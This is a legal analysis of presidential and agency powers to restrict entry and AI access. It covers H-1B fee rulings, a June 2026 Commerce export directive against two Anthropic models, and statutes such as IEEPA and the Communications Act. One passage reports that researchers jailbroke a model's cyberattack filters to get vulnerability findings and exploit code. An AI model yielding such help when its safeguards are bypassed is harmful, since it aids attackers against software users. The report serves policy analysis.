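In September 2025, Trump again restricted entry on H-1B visas, this time letting workers in if someone paid. Judge Leo Sorokin's later ruling, reprinted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), describes the order as a "$100,000 payment requirement for employers" seeking new H-1B visas. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the payment generally applied when a worker needed a visa from a consulate abroad. Employers did not owe it for extensions or for most workers already in the country. These limits helped the government present the payment as a condition of entry.

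The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities challenged the $100,000 H-1B fee in Washington and lost. On 23 December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell upheld the order on a "straightforward reading of congressional statutes", as quoted in Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit* (2026). The argument is that a President who can keep out a whole class of workers, or impose "any restrictions" on their entry, can also admit only those whose employers pay the fee.

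Howell also rejected the claim that the agencies acted unlawfully by carrying out the order. The education news site K-12 Dive reports her view that they "had no other course of action", because an agency may not ignore a binding presidential directive. If that is right, a proclamation lets the government skip the public notice and reasoned explanation that agencies must normally give.

The challengers appealed. At the hearing on 9 March 2026, two D.C. Circuit judges seemed uneasy with the government's claim that courts could not review the payment, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. DHS* (2026). By then the Chamber had a new argument, based on the Supreme Court's 20 February ruling that an emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* quotes a letter from the Chamber's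 lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, telling the appeals court that the payment, like the tariffs, "plainly is an exercise of Congress’s taxing power".

On 8 June 2026 Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled for 20 states that had brought their own case, although the legal website Lawfare had thought Howell's ruling might hurt the other lawsuits. According to the Washington Examiner's *Obama judge deals blow to Trump's $100,000 tax on H-1B visa workers*, he found that the payment's "substance and application" made it a tax, which Congress had not authorised Trump to impose. The administration had argued that it was only restricting the entry of people it considered detrimental, as Trump had done during the pandemic.

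Sorokin's reasoning is narrower than the objection to domestic policy and harder to answer. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so a judge can reject the payment without deciding whether the President may protect American workers or whether he sincerely meant to. The government's reply depends on stretching "restrictions" to cover raising money from employers inside the country.

The later rulings have mostly gone against the government. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend Sorokin's decision during the appeal in its *Order of Court* (2026) of 24 July, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. By early October a judge in California had also thrown out the agencies' policies for collecting the payment because the agencies had not followed rulemaking procedures, according to Law360's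 *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. That ruling conflicts with Howell's view that the agencies could simply obey the proclamation.

Trump nevertheless renewed the order in September (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security had meanwhile begun an ordinary rulemaking for a fee of $103,265 and took public comments until 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). If that rule survives, employers will pay slightly more than Trump first demanded, and the courts will have done little more than delay the fee.

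### Suspending entry or using it as a lever

These cases suggest testing whether an order under Section 212(f) suspends entry or uses entry as leverage to regulate something else. No court has adopted the test in those words, and leverage alone cannot make an order unlawful, because the travel ban that the Supreme Court upheld in 2018 was partly meant to push foreign governments to share better records. But those governments were abroad, and the ban dealt with the risk from their citizens whether or not the governments cooperated.

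One way to apply the test is to ask whether an order would achieve its stated purpose if everyone it covered stayed at home. A travel ban would, and so would the 2020 work visa order, which was meant to leave jobs for Americans, and probably the health insurance order. On this test, the government should have won the work visa and health insurance cases unless the orders conflicted with rules Congress had written. The Harvard order fails because the security risk Trump described would be the same if the students went to another university. The H-1B payment falls in between, because it keeps some workers out but also operates as intended when an employer pays and the worker arrives. The removals in *RAICES* fail because they concern people who have already entered.

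The test order for AI would not get as far as this question, because it suspends access to software rather than anyone's entry. The closest a President could come under Section 212(f) is to bar the entry of foreign engineers coming to work for any company that offers the public a model capable of serious cyberattacks. The government could cite Howell's ruling to argue that this is a restriction on entry. The companies could respond, citing Burroughs's ruling, that the same engineers may still come to work for anyone else. A company singled out for its views could also claim retaliation. Even if the government won, the order would only make hiring harder, and American customers could still use the models.

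## The view that export law already lets the executive suspend model access

Export law controls what leaves the United States, unlike Section 212(f), which controls who enters. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to restrict access to two AI models, which is the closest any official has come to issuing the test order. The officials thought they needed no new statute. Parts of their legal case are sound, but their claim that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export is weak.

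### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

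Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, requiring it to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

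Export law treats permanent residents and some other non-citizens with protected status, such as refugees, as domestic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, but he did not set out the evidence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only when the company refused. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey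 Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the jailbreak narrow and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

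Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, while the government offered the public no technical evidence during the dispute. Some observers suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. None of this proves that Commerce acted in bad faith, since officials could have been both hostile to the company and sincerely worried about its model.

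Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

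On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter described by DW, he said he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. In its own published list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work with the government, but the licence requirement still gave Commerce bargaining power over an American company, much as the travel ban had given the administration bargaining power over foreign governments.

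### The government's legal case

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act, codified in the United States Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), requires the President to control exports of goods, software and technology. One of its aims is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and "prove detrimental to the national security of the United States". This language resembles that of Section 212(f), although national security is a narrower ground than the country's "interests", the term used in Section 212(f).

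The Act defines an export broadly, to include both sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's home country. Sharing source code with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, can count as an export to Canada.

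Congress also told Commerce to set up ways to notify people individually that they need a licence. The Bureau does this with is-informed letters, which require no public rulemaking, and has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters usually restrict dealings with particular customers. It adds that the government keeps them private and often follows them with public restrictions.

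Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including controls imposed by individual notice. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

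These provisions give the government a respectable argument. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could plausibly be essential to national security, and foreign spies would want it. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who question much of the order, accept that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave the finding a factual basis. The government could also argue that Anthropic had no way to tell an intelligence officer from any other customer, so an order naming only known spies would have stopped very few of them.

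The Act also makes the finding hard to challenge. Section 4821 exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. Commerce therefore does not have to take public comments under that law, and a company cannot use it to have a decision overturned as arbitrary. The company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, though judges usually require a clear violation for the second argument. Anthropic probably could not have won in court just by showing that other models had the same abilities.

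### Limits in the provisions Lutnick cited

Section 4821 is less useful to the government for the interim controls. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the United States Code allows those controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires an interagency process that considers how a control would affect American development of the technology and includes a public comment period. The export law itself requires this comment period, and section 4821 waives only the general duty to take public comment.

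Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed this process and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. He may be right about such letters in general, but section 4817 has its own requirement.

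The text requires officials to identify the technology before they impose interim controls. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described the law in much the same way a month after it passed. The government could argue that interim controls would be useless if officials had to wait for a full review, but the controls are interim because they can come before detailed regulations.

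The military-intelligence rule requires no such process, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it is limited to military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

Because the rule also covers diversion, the government could argue that a customer in Canada might pass the model's answers to Beijing. That is possible, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service useful to spies, and the list of countries would no longer limit where the rule applies. The rule would better support an order to block users in the listed countries and look for people acting on their behalf.

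In section 4812, Congress also gave the President power to control Americans' activities that relate to specific foreign military intelligence services. The government could use this power to forbid Anthropic from serving those services, and it would not have to show that model access is an export. The power would be a poor basis for cutting off ordinary foreign users, such as a programmer in Toronto, who have no connection to those services.

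The two sides also seem to have had different standards for when a model is dangerous enough to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling a model because it lets an adversary do something new from controlling it just because it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models matters a great deal under the first standard but very little under the second. Hoefer takes the second seriously because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread.

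The Act gives Anthropic's standard some support. Congress wrote that controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers already offer the same items. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says found the same vulnerabilities, comes from a Chinese company. But what Congress wrote is a statement of policy, and section 4821 would make it hard for a company to enforce in court.

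### Whether using a model exports it

Export controls fit a model's weights well, since the weights are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on them would therefore not affect ordinary users, only the foreign employees who work with the weights. Some of those employees might be the best able to fix a jailbreak.

To restrict ordinary users, Commerce had to treat access to the running model as an export, which contradicted its own earlier advice. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises three opinions that the Bureau gave on cloud computing, in which customers use programs or processing power on someone else's machines:

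- In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce and send abroad.
- In 2011 it advised that such a company does not need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it advised that letting people use software online, without downloading it, does not export the software.

The 2014 opinion comes closest to Fable 5, since customers use the model online and never download it. The government's best reply is that the opinions answered specific questions about much less dangerous services. It could also cite section 4812(c), which requires the President to apply controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", and argue that selling access as a service makes no difference. But that provision applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the government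 would first have to show that one of these took place.

Another problem is that, for foreigners inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the Bureau said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees an answer and learns nothing directly about the weights or the code.

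Under the regulations, giving object code (the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read) to a foreigner in the United States is also not a deemed export. The recipient then has a working copy of the program, which is much more than someone gets by typing questions into Fable 5.

The government's theory could give Anthropic another defence. The regulations exempt software that its maker has already made widely available. If letting people use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic arguably released it to the public on 9 June, three days before the letter. The argument would not work for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

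A related limit protects "informational materials", such as books and films. IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind many sanctions, exempts these materials, and section 4813(b) of the export law forbids controls on items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless treats the limit as a feature of IEEPA that export law lacks. It is unsettled whether an AI model or its answers qualify as informational materials.

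### What the House thought the law covered

On 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter, the House voted 369–22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It would also add remote access to the provision on individual notices, known as is-informed letters, which suggests that its drafters did not think these letters could already restrict remote access.

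The debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) also suggests that existing export controls may not cover remote access. Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". His Democratic counterpart, Gabe Amo, said only that the law did not "explicitly cover" it. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced a companion bill, said the Bureau had no authority to require a licence when foreigners train AI models on American chips through the cloud.

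This evidence is limited because courts are wary of using a later Congress's views to interpret an earlier law, and members sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting advanced chips, and said little about people using finished models. In the steel case, Congress had considered and refused to grant a seizure power, whereas here one chamber had voted to grant the power and the other had not decided.

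Even so, members of both parties described the law this way before anyone was arguing about Anthropic, and Commerce took the same view in its own opinions, which is awkward for the government. The bill was pending in the Senate Banking Committee in March. On 25 June, almost two weeks after Lutnick's letter, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still urged Congress to close the "loophole". If the bill became law, it would fix the weakest part of the government's case, but it would apply only to foreign persons.

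### Answers as exports, and copying by distillation

Rozenshtein suggests a way for the government to avoid the argument about access. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing working attack code might therefore itself be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it.

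This is the government's most promising theory, but it does not fit the letter Lutnick sent. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, did not mention particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items those answers would help someone develop. Commerce's 2009 opinion also poses a difficulty because it made the customer responsible for exporting data produced on rented computers. The government could distinguish that opinion on the ground that a company renting out computers runs its customer's program, while an AI company's own model writes the answer.

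A larger problem is that most of the model's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. A control on dangerous answers would require Anthropic to block those answers, which its filters already tried to do. It would justify cutting off all foreign access only if the filters could not be trusted, and Rozenshtein points out that their reliability was in dispute.

The government could also argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because enough access may let a competitor reproduce much of what the model can do. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

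The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code even though skilled engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also depends on asking a model many questions, so it is a good reason to limit suspicious accounts that send enormous numbers of them, but not to cut off a foreign lawyer who sends ten a day.

Hoefer mentions a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That concern would have been a stronger reason for export controls than the jailbreak. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

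### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

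Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction while the case was pending. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. It also claimed that the models or their answers were protected informational materials. Section 4821 does not bar claims of this kind.

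Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access and left little for the court to block. No ruling has been reported in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so the government's theory remains untested. Lutnick also did not concede that the theory was wrong. He said only that the Bureau had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

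Commerce may benefit from the power it claimed even without a ruling. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next AI company to submit to testing, which is voluntary under Trump's executive order of 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By the day Lutnick eased the order, another developer had limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

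### How the directive compares with Section 212(f)

The June 2026 directive gave one official much of the practical power that Section 212(f) gives a President, but the two differ in several ways.

| | Section 212(f) | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Any group of foreigners seeking entry, as the President defines it | Two named models from one company, and all foreign persons who might use them |
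| Finding | Entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States" | Unacceptable risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence |
| Speed | On the date the President chooses; five days after signing for the June 2025 travel ban | On receipt; Anthropic shut the models down within hours |
| Duration | As long as the President thinks necessary | Until Commerce sent a new letter; 18 days in practice |
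| Publicity | Public proclamation, usually with reasons | Private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
| Review | Courts have heard challenges but defer heavily on the finding | No ordinary review of agency decisions; constitutional claims and claims of exceeding the statute remain |

The export power carries conditions that section 212(f) lacks. Congress required officials to consider the economic effects fully before using it, and to use it "only to the extent necessary". But section 4821 removes the usual way of enforcing these conditions, which weakens them as a restraint on officials. The secrecy of is-informed letters makes this worse, because companies and users outside the dispute may not know what the government has found or whether it treats rival models the same way. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that officials increasingly make major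 policy through private letters to individual companies.

Neither power is a power over Americans, and this shared limit matters more for the test order. Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to cut off any American customer in the United States. These customers lost access because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. A provider that checked its users' nationality could have complied and kept serving such customers.

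## The view that no existing statute allows a general halt

Export law lets the government restrict foreigners' access to a model, but the test order would cut off Americans too, so it needs another legal authority. Lawyers who have looked for one have mostly been doubtful. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (May 2026) considered whether the Trump administration could force AI companies to submit new models for government vetting before release. They quickly dismissed the Communications Act and IEEPA, the emergency powers law, because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading of either. They examined the Defense Production Act more closely but found it an unlikely basis too, and recommended voluntary testing instead.

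Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an earlier survey for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. They called the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA "particularly promising" for tracking and licensing advanced AI. But they deliberately included long shots, and their short answer was "no" when they asked whether existing law could support a complete licensing system. Since then, Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order in 2025 and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in 2026 have weakened the case for two of the powers they favoured.

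Neither work considers a general halt. A government may have the power to stop something without having the power to vet it, even though vetting sounds milder. Ball and Frazier left export controls off their shortlist, and five weeks later Commerce used those controls to restrict Anthropic's models, while testing was still voluntary. Each statute therefore needs to be checked separately against the test order.

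### Section 212(f) covers only people

A President could not use Section 212(f) to issue the test order, because the section applies only to aliens. An alien has to be a person, which immigration law defines as an individual or an organisation, and a model is neither. The section also covers only the entry of aliens "as immigrants or nonimmigrants", categories that don't apply to software. Even if an American downloaded the weights of a Chinese model, no alien would have entered the country.

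*Trump v. Hawaii* would not help a President use section 212(f) to halt AI systems. The Supreme Court deferred to the President on whether letting certain people in would harm the country, but it did not let him decide what counts as an alien.

### Closing communication facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is section 606 in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, is a much closer fit. It lets the President close private communication facilities by proclamation if he thinks this necessary for national security or defence. Executives who wilfully defied such an order would risk a year in prison. Congress wrote separate powers for wire and radio, each with a different trigger.

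The President can use the wire power, added in January 1942, only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". He may then close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress also reserved the right to end it sooner by a resolution that the President cannot veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against similar provisions probably makes that limit unenforceable.

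Whether a data centre is a wire facility depends on how broadly the Act's definition is read. Wire communication includes sending writing and signals by cable, together with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Users' questions and a model's answers are writing that usually travels at least partly by cable, and a data centre receives the questions and sends the answers. Congress was also considering more than telephone companies. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, 1941), published eleven days after Pearl Harbor, pointed out that companies in other businesses owned thousands of miles of wire.

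This reading is mistaken because a telephone exchange exists to carry messages, whereas a data centre sends and receives them so that people can use its computers. If sending and receiving messages were enough, every bank and hospital with an internet connection would be a wire facility. The committee described a narrower purpose, to let the President act "in particular instances" when the military needed a line at once. It said no agency planned to take over communication systems in general.

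The President would have less trouble meeting the trigger, at least if a hostile state were involved. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher, explains in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* that neither courts nor regulators have given "war" a workable meaning in a neighbouring part of the section, and that cyberwarfare makes the word even harder to define. In the old cases, courts deferred heavily to the President. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), which arose from President Wilson's wartime takeover of the telephone system, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a "mere excess or abuse of discretion" in using a power that Congress had given.

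Courts might show the same deference to a President who proclaimed a threat of war because a foreign military was using AI to attack American power stations. But the Court in *Dakota Central* distinguished the abuse of a power from the lack of one, and whether Congress gave the President any power over data centres is a question about the lack of power. The trigger would also be much harder to meet if the danger came from criminals, which could easily happen with a model that lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks.

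The radio power requires only a proclaimed national emergency. The President may then close a radio station, or a device that emits radio waves across a very wide range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Bullock and colleagues suggest that this might describe most modern computers, which emit such waves and can be used for navigation. They doubt that courts would agree, and note that some servers send their data only through optical fibre.

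The history makes this reading even less likely. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended the radio power in 1951 to cover facilities "which might be useful to an enemy for navigational purposes". Roosevelt used the power three days after Pearl Harbor, when he issued an order on the use and control of radio stations, although Bullock and colleagues write that no one has ever used it. His order concerned transmitters, however, and no President has used Section 706 to shut down computers.

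Both powers are also poorly suited to suspending an AI system, because they close places and equipment. A large data centre may run a dangerous model alongside a hospital's records and a shop's website. The President could close the whole centre, but Section 706 gives him no power to suspend only the model.

### Foreign threats and foreign property

Presidents have found it easy to meet the conditions for using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Dozens of these emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The President must renew each one every year, but Congress can end one against his wishes only with enough votes to override a veto.

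After declaring an emergency, the President may "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" a long list of dealings, including the use of property. These words would cover a shutdown. Biden's 2023 plan to make cloud computing companies check the identities of foreign customers relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

IEEPA's property powers cover only property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases, and the government could point out that large AI companies have foreign investors. But a foreign fund that owns shares in an American company does not obviously have an interest in that company's contract with a dentist in Ohio. If it did, IEEPA would cover nearly every large business in the country. The licensing rules that Bullock and colleagues thought possible were narrower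 and would have applied to foreign companies selling models in the United States and to American companies selling abroad.

Some models also spread without a sale. Massey (2025) observes in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that people can use open-source software without a transaction, so foreign investment controls that require a transaction do not cover it. IEEPA is somewhat broader because it also covers the "use" of property. But the government would still have to find a foreign interest in a copy of a model that an American had downloaded for free and was running at home.

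In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which lets the Commerce Department ban communications technology that foreign adversaries design, make or supply if it poses an unacceptable security risk. Commerce used the order in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and could plausibly do the same to a Chinese chatbot. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 directive calls the order an awkward basis for restricting Anthropic's models, because Trump designed it for imports and officials must identify a foreign adversary. The order is also subject to all of IEEPA's limits, because an executive order cannot expand the statute behind it.

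### The TikTok rulings

Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 is the closest courts have come to reviewing a presidential halt of a popular online service. That August he relied on the emergency declared in Executive Order 13873 to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, which owned the app. The Commerce Department then barred American app stores from offering TikTok, and was due to stop other companies from hosting it that November. IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement was easy to meet because ByteDance was Chinese.

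The TikTok ban failed because Congress had exempted two kinds of exchange from IEEPA. The statute bars the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of information and informational materials. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app store ban in September 2020 and the remaining restrictions in December. Between those rulings, in *Marland v. Trump*, three people who made videos for the app persuaded Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia to block the restrictions due in November.

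The government had argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not users' videos. Both judges thought this was the kind of indirect regulation that Congress had ruled out, since the government was stopping the deals to keep Americans from using the app. Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021 before any appeals court decided the question. Congress eventually passed a law specifically about TikTok.

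An order against AI models would meet the same objection, because stopping companies from offering a model also stops the exchange of text, images and computer code. But the government would have two arguments it did not have against TikTok. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules have long limited the exemption to material that already exists when a transaction takes place, and a model writes each answer only on request. Attack code is also more like a burglar's tool than a film. Neither argument would justify cutting off the many users who ask for help with letters or homework.

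The test order would be hard to justify under IEEPA, which requires a foreign interest and exempts imported and exported information. The government can more easily show a foreign interest when a foreigner uses an American model, but the model's answer then crosses a border and may be exempt. The exemption matters less when an American uses the model at home, because nothing crosses a border, but the government then has trouble finding a foreign interest.

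### The tariff ruling and major questions

IEEPA became a weaker basis for ambitious orders on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not let the President impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then put duties on goods from nearly every country. The government argued that two words in the law, "regulate" and "importation", gave him this power, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that they "cannot bear such weight".

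Part of Roberts's reasoning helps a President who wants to halt AI. He explained that a tariff raises revenue, which no other power on IEEPA's list does, and he gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the list allows. A ban is therefore easier to fit within IEEPA's wording than a tax, so the President might be able to prohibit the use of a foreign chatbot even though he could not impose a charge on each question.

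The rest of the opinion is less helpful to him. Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine and found no clear authorisation from Congress. He noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence, and that the sums involved were far larger than in earlier cases, which included one on $430 billion of student debt and another on a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. Roberts refused the government's request for an exception for emergency laws, quoting Justice Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

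Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. So no majority supported applying the doctrine to IEEPA.

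That split would probably matter less for the test order. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito all joined the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which applied the doctrine to domestic regulation. An order that stops American companies from serving American customers is mostly domestic, even if the danger comes partly from abroad, so the government would have trouble claiming the foreign affairs exception that the dissenters wanted. The other three justices had already shown they would read an emergency law narrowly without the doctrine.

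The government could reply that a halt limited to models capable of serious cyberattacks is not a major question, since weaker models would remain available. It could add that Roberts relied heavily on Congress's exclusive power to tax and accepted that Congress may give Presidents "substantial authority and flexibility" over security. These arguments are reasonable, but they would be stronger for a short suspension of one or two models. The test order has no end date and would cover some of the most capable models on the market. Businesses that rely on those models would lose them immediately, under a law that no President appears to have used to stop an American company from offering its own product to the public.

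The doctrine would also hurt the government's case under Section 706. A President would be using a 1934 definition of wire communication to claim power over a new industry, and judges often treat a long period without similar claims as evidence that Congress never gave the power.

### Directing the economy for defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broadly worded and does not require a foreign threat. Its Title I lets the President make companies put defence contracts first. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which gives him almost as much discretion as Section 212(f). Congress has expanded the definition of "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based". Under official guidance, the Title I powers can be used against cyberattacks.

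Using this language, a President could allocate a dangerous model's services to the people who defend power grids and banks, and leave nothing for the public. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Bullock and colleagues write that the government could also allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of building dangerous models. They call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and think it unlikely. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, though Trump invoked it in April 2020, early in the pandemic, to restrict exports of scarce masks and gloves.

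Congress also restricted allocation in the same section. The President may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The worry behind the test order is that too many people can use the model, which is the opposite of scarcity. The government might answer that an AI service is not a "material", but a court would then wonder why Congress protected civilian buyers of steel and not civilian users of software. A bill to renew the Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in March, would limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

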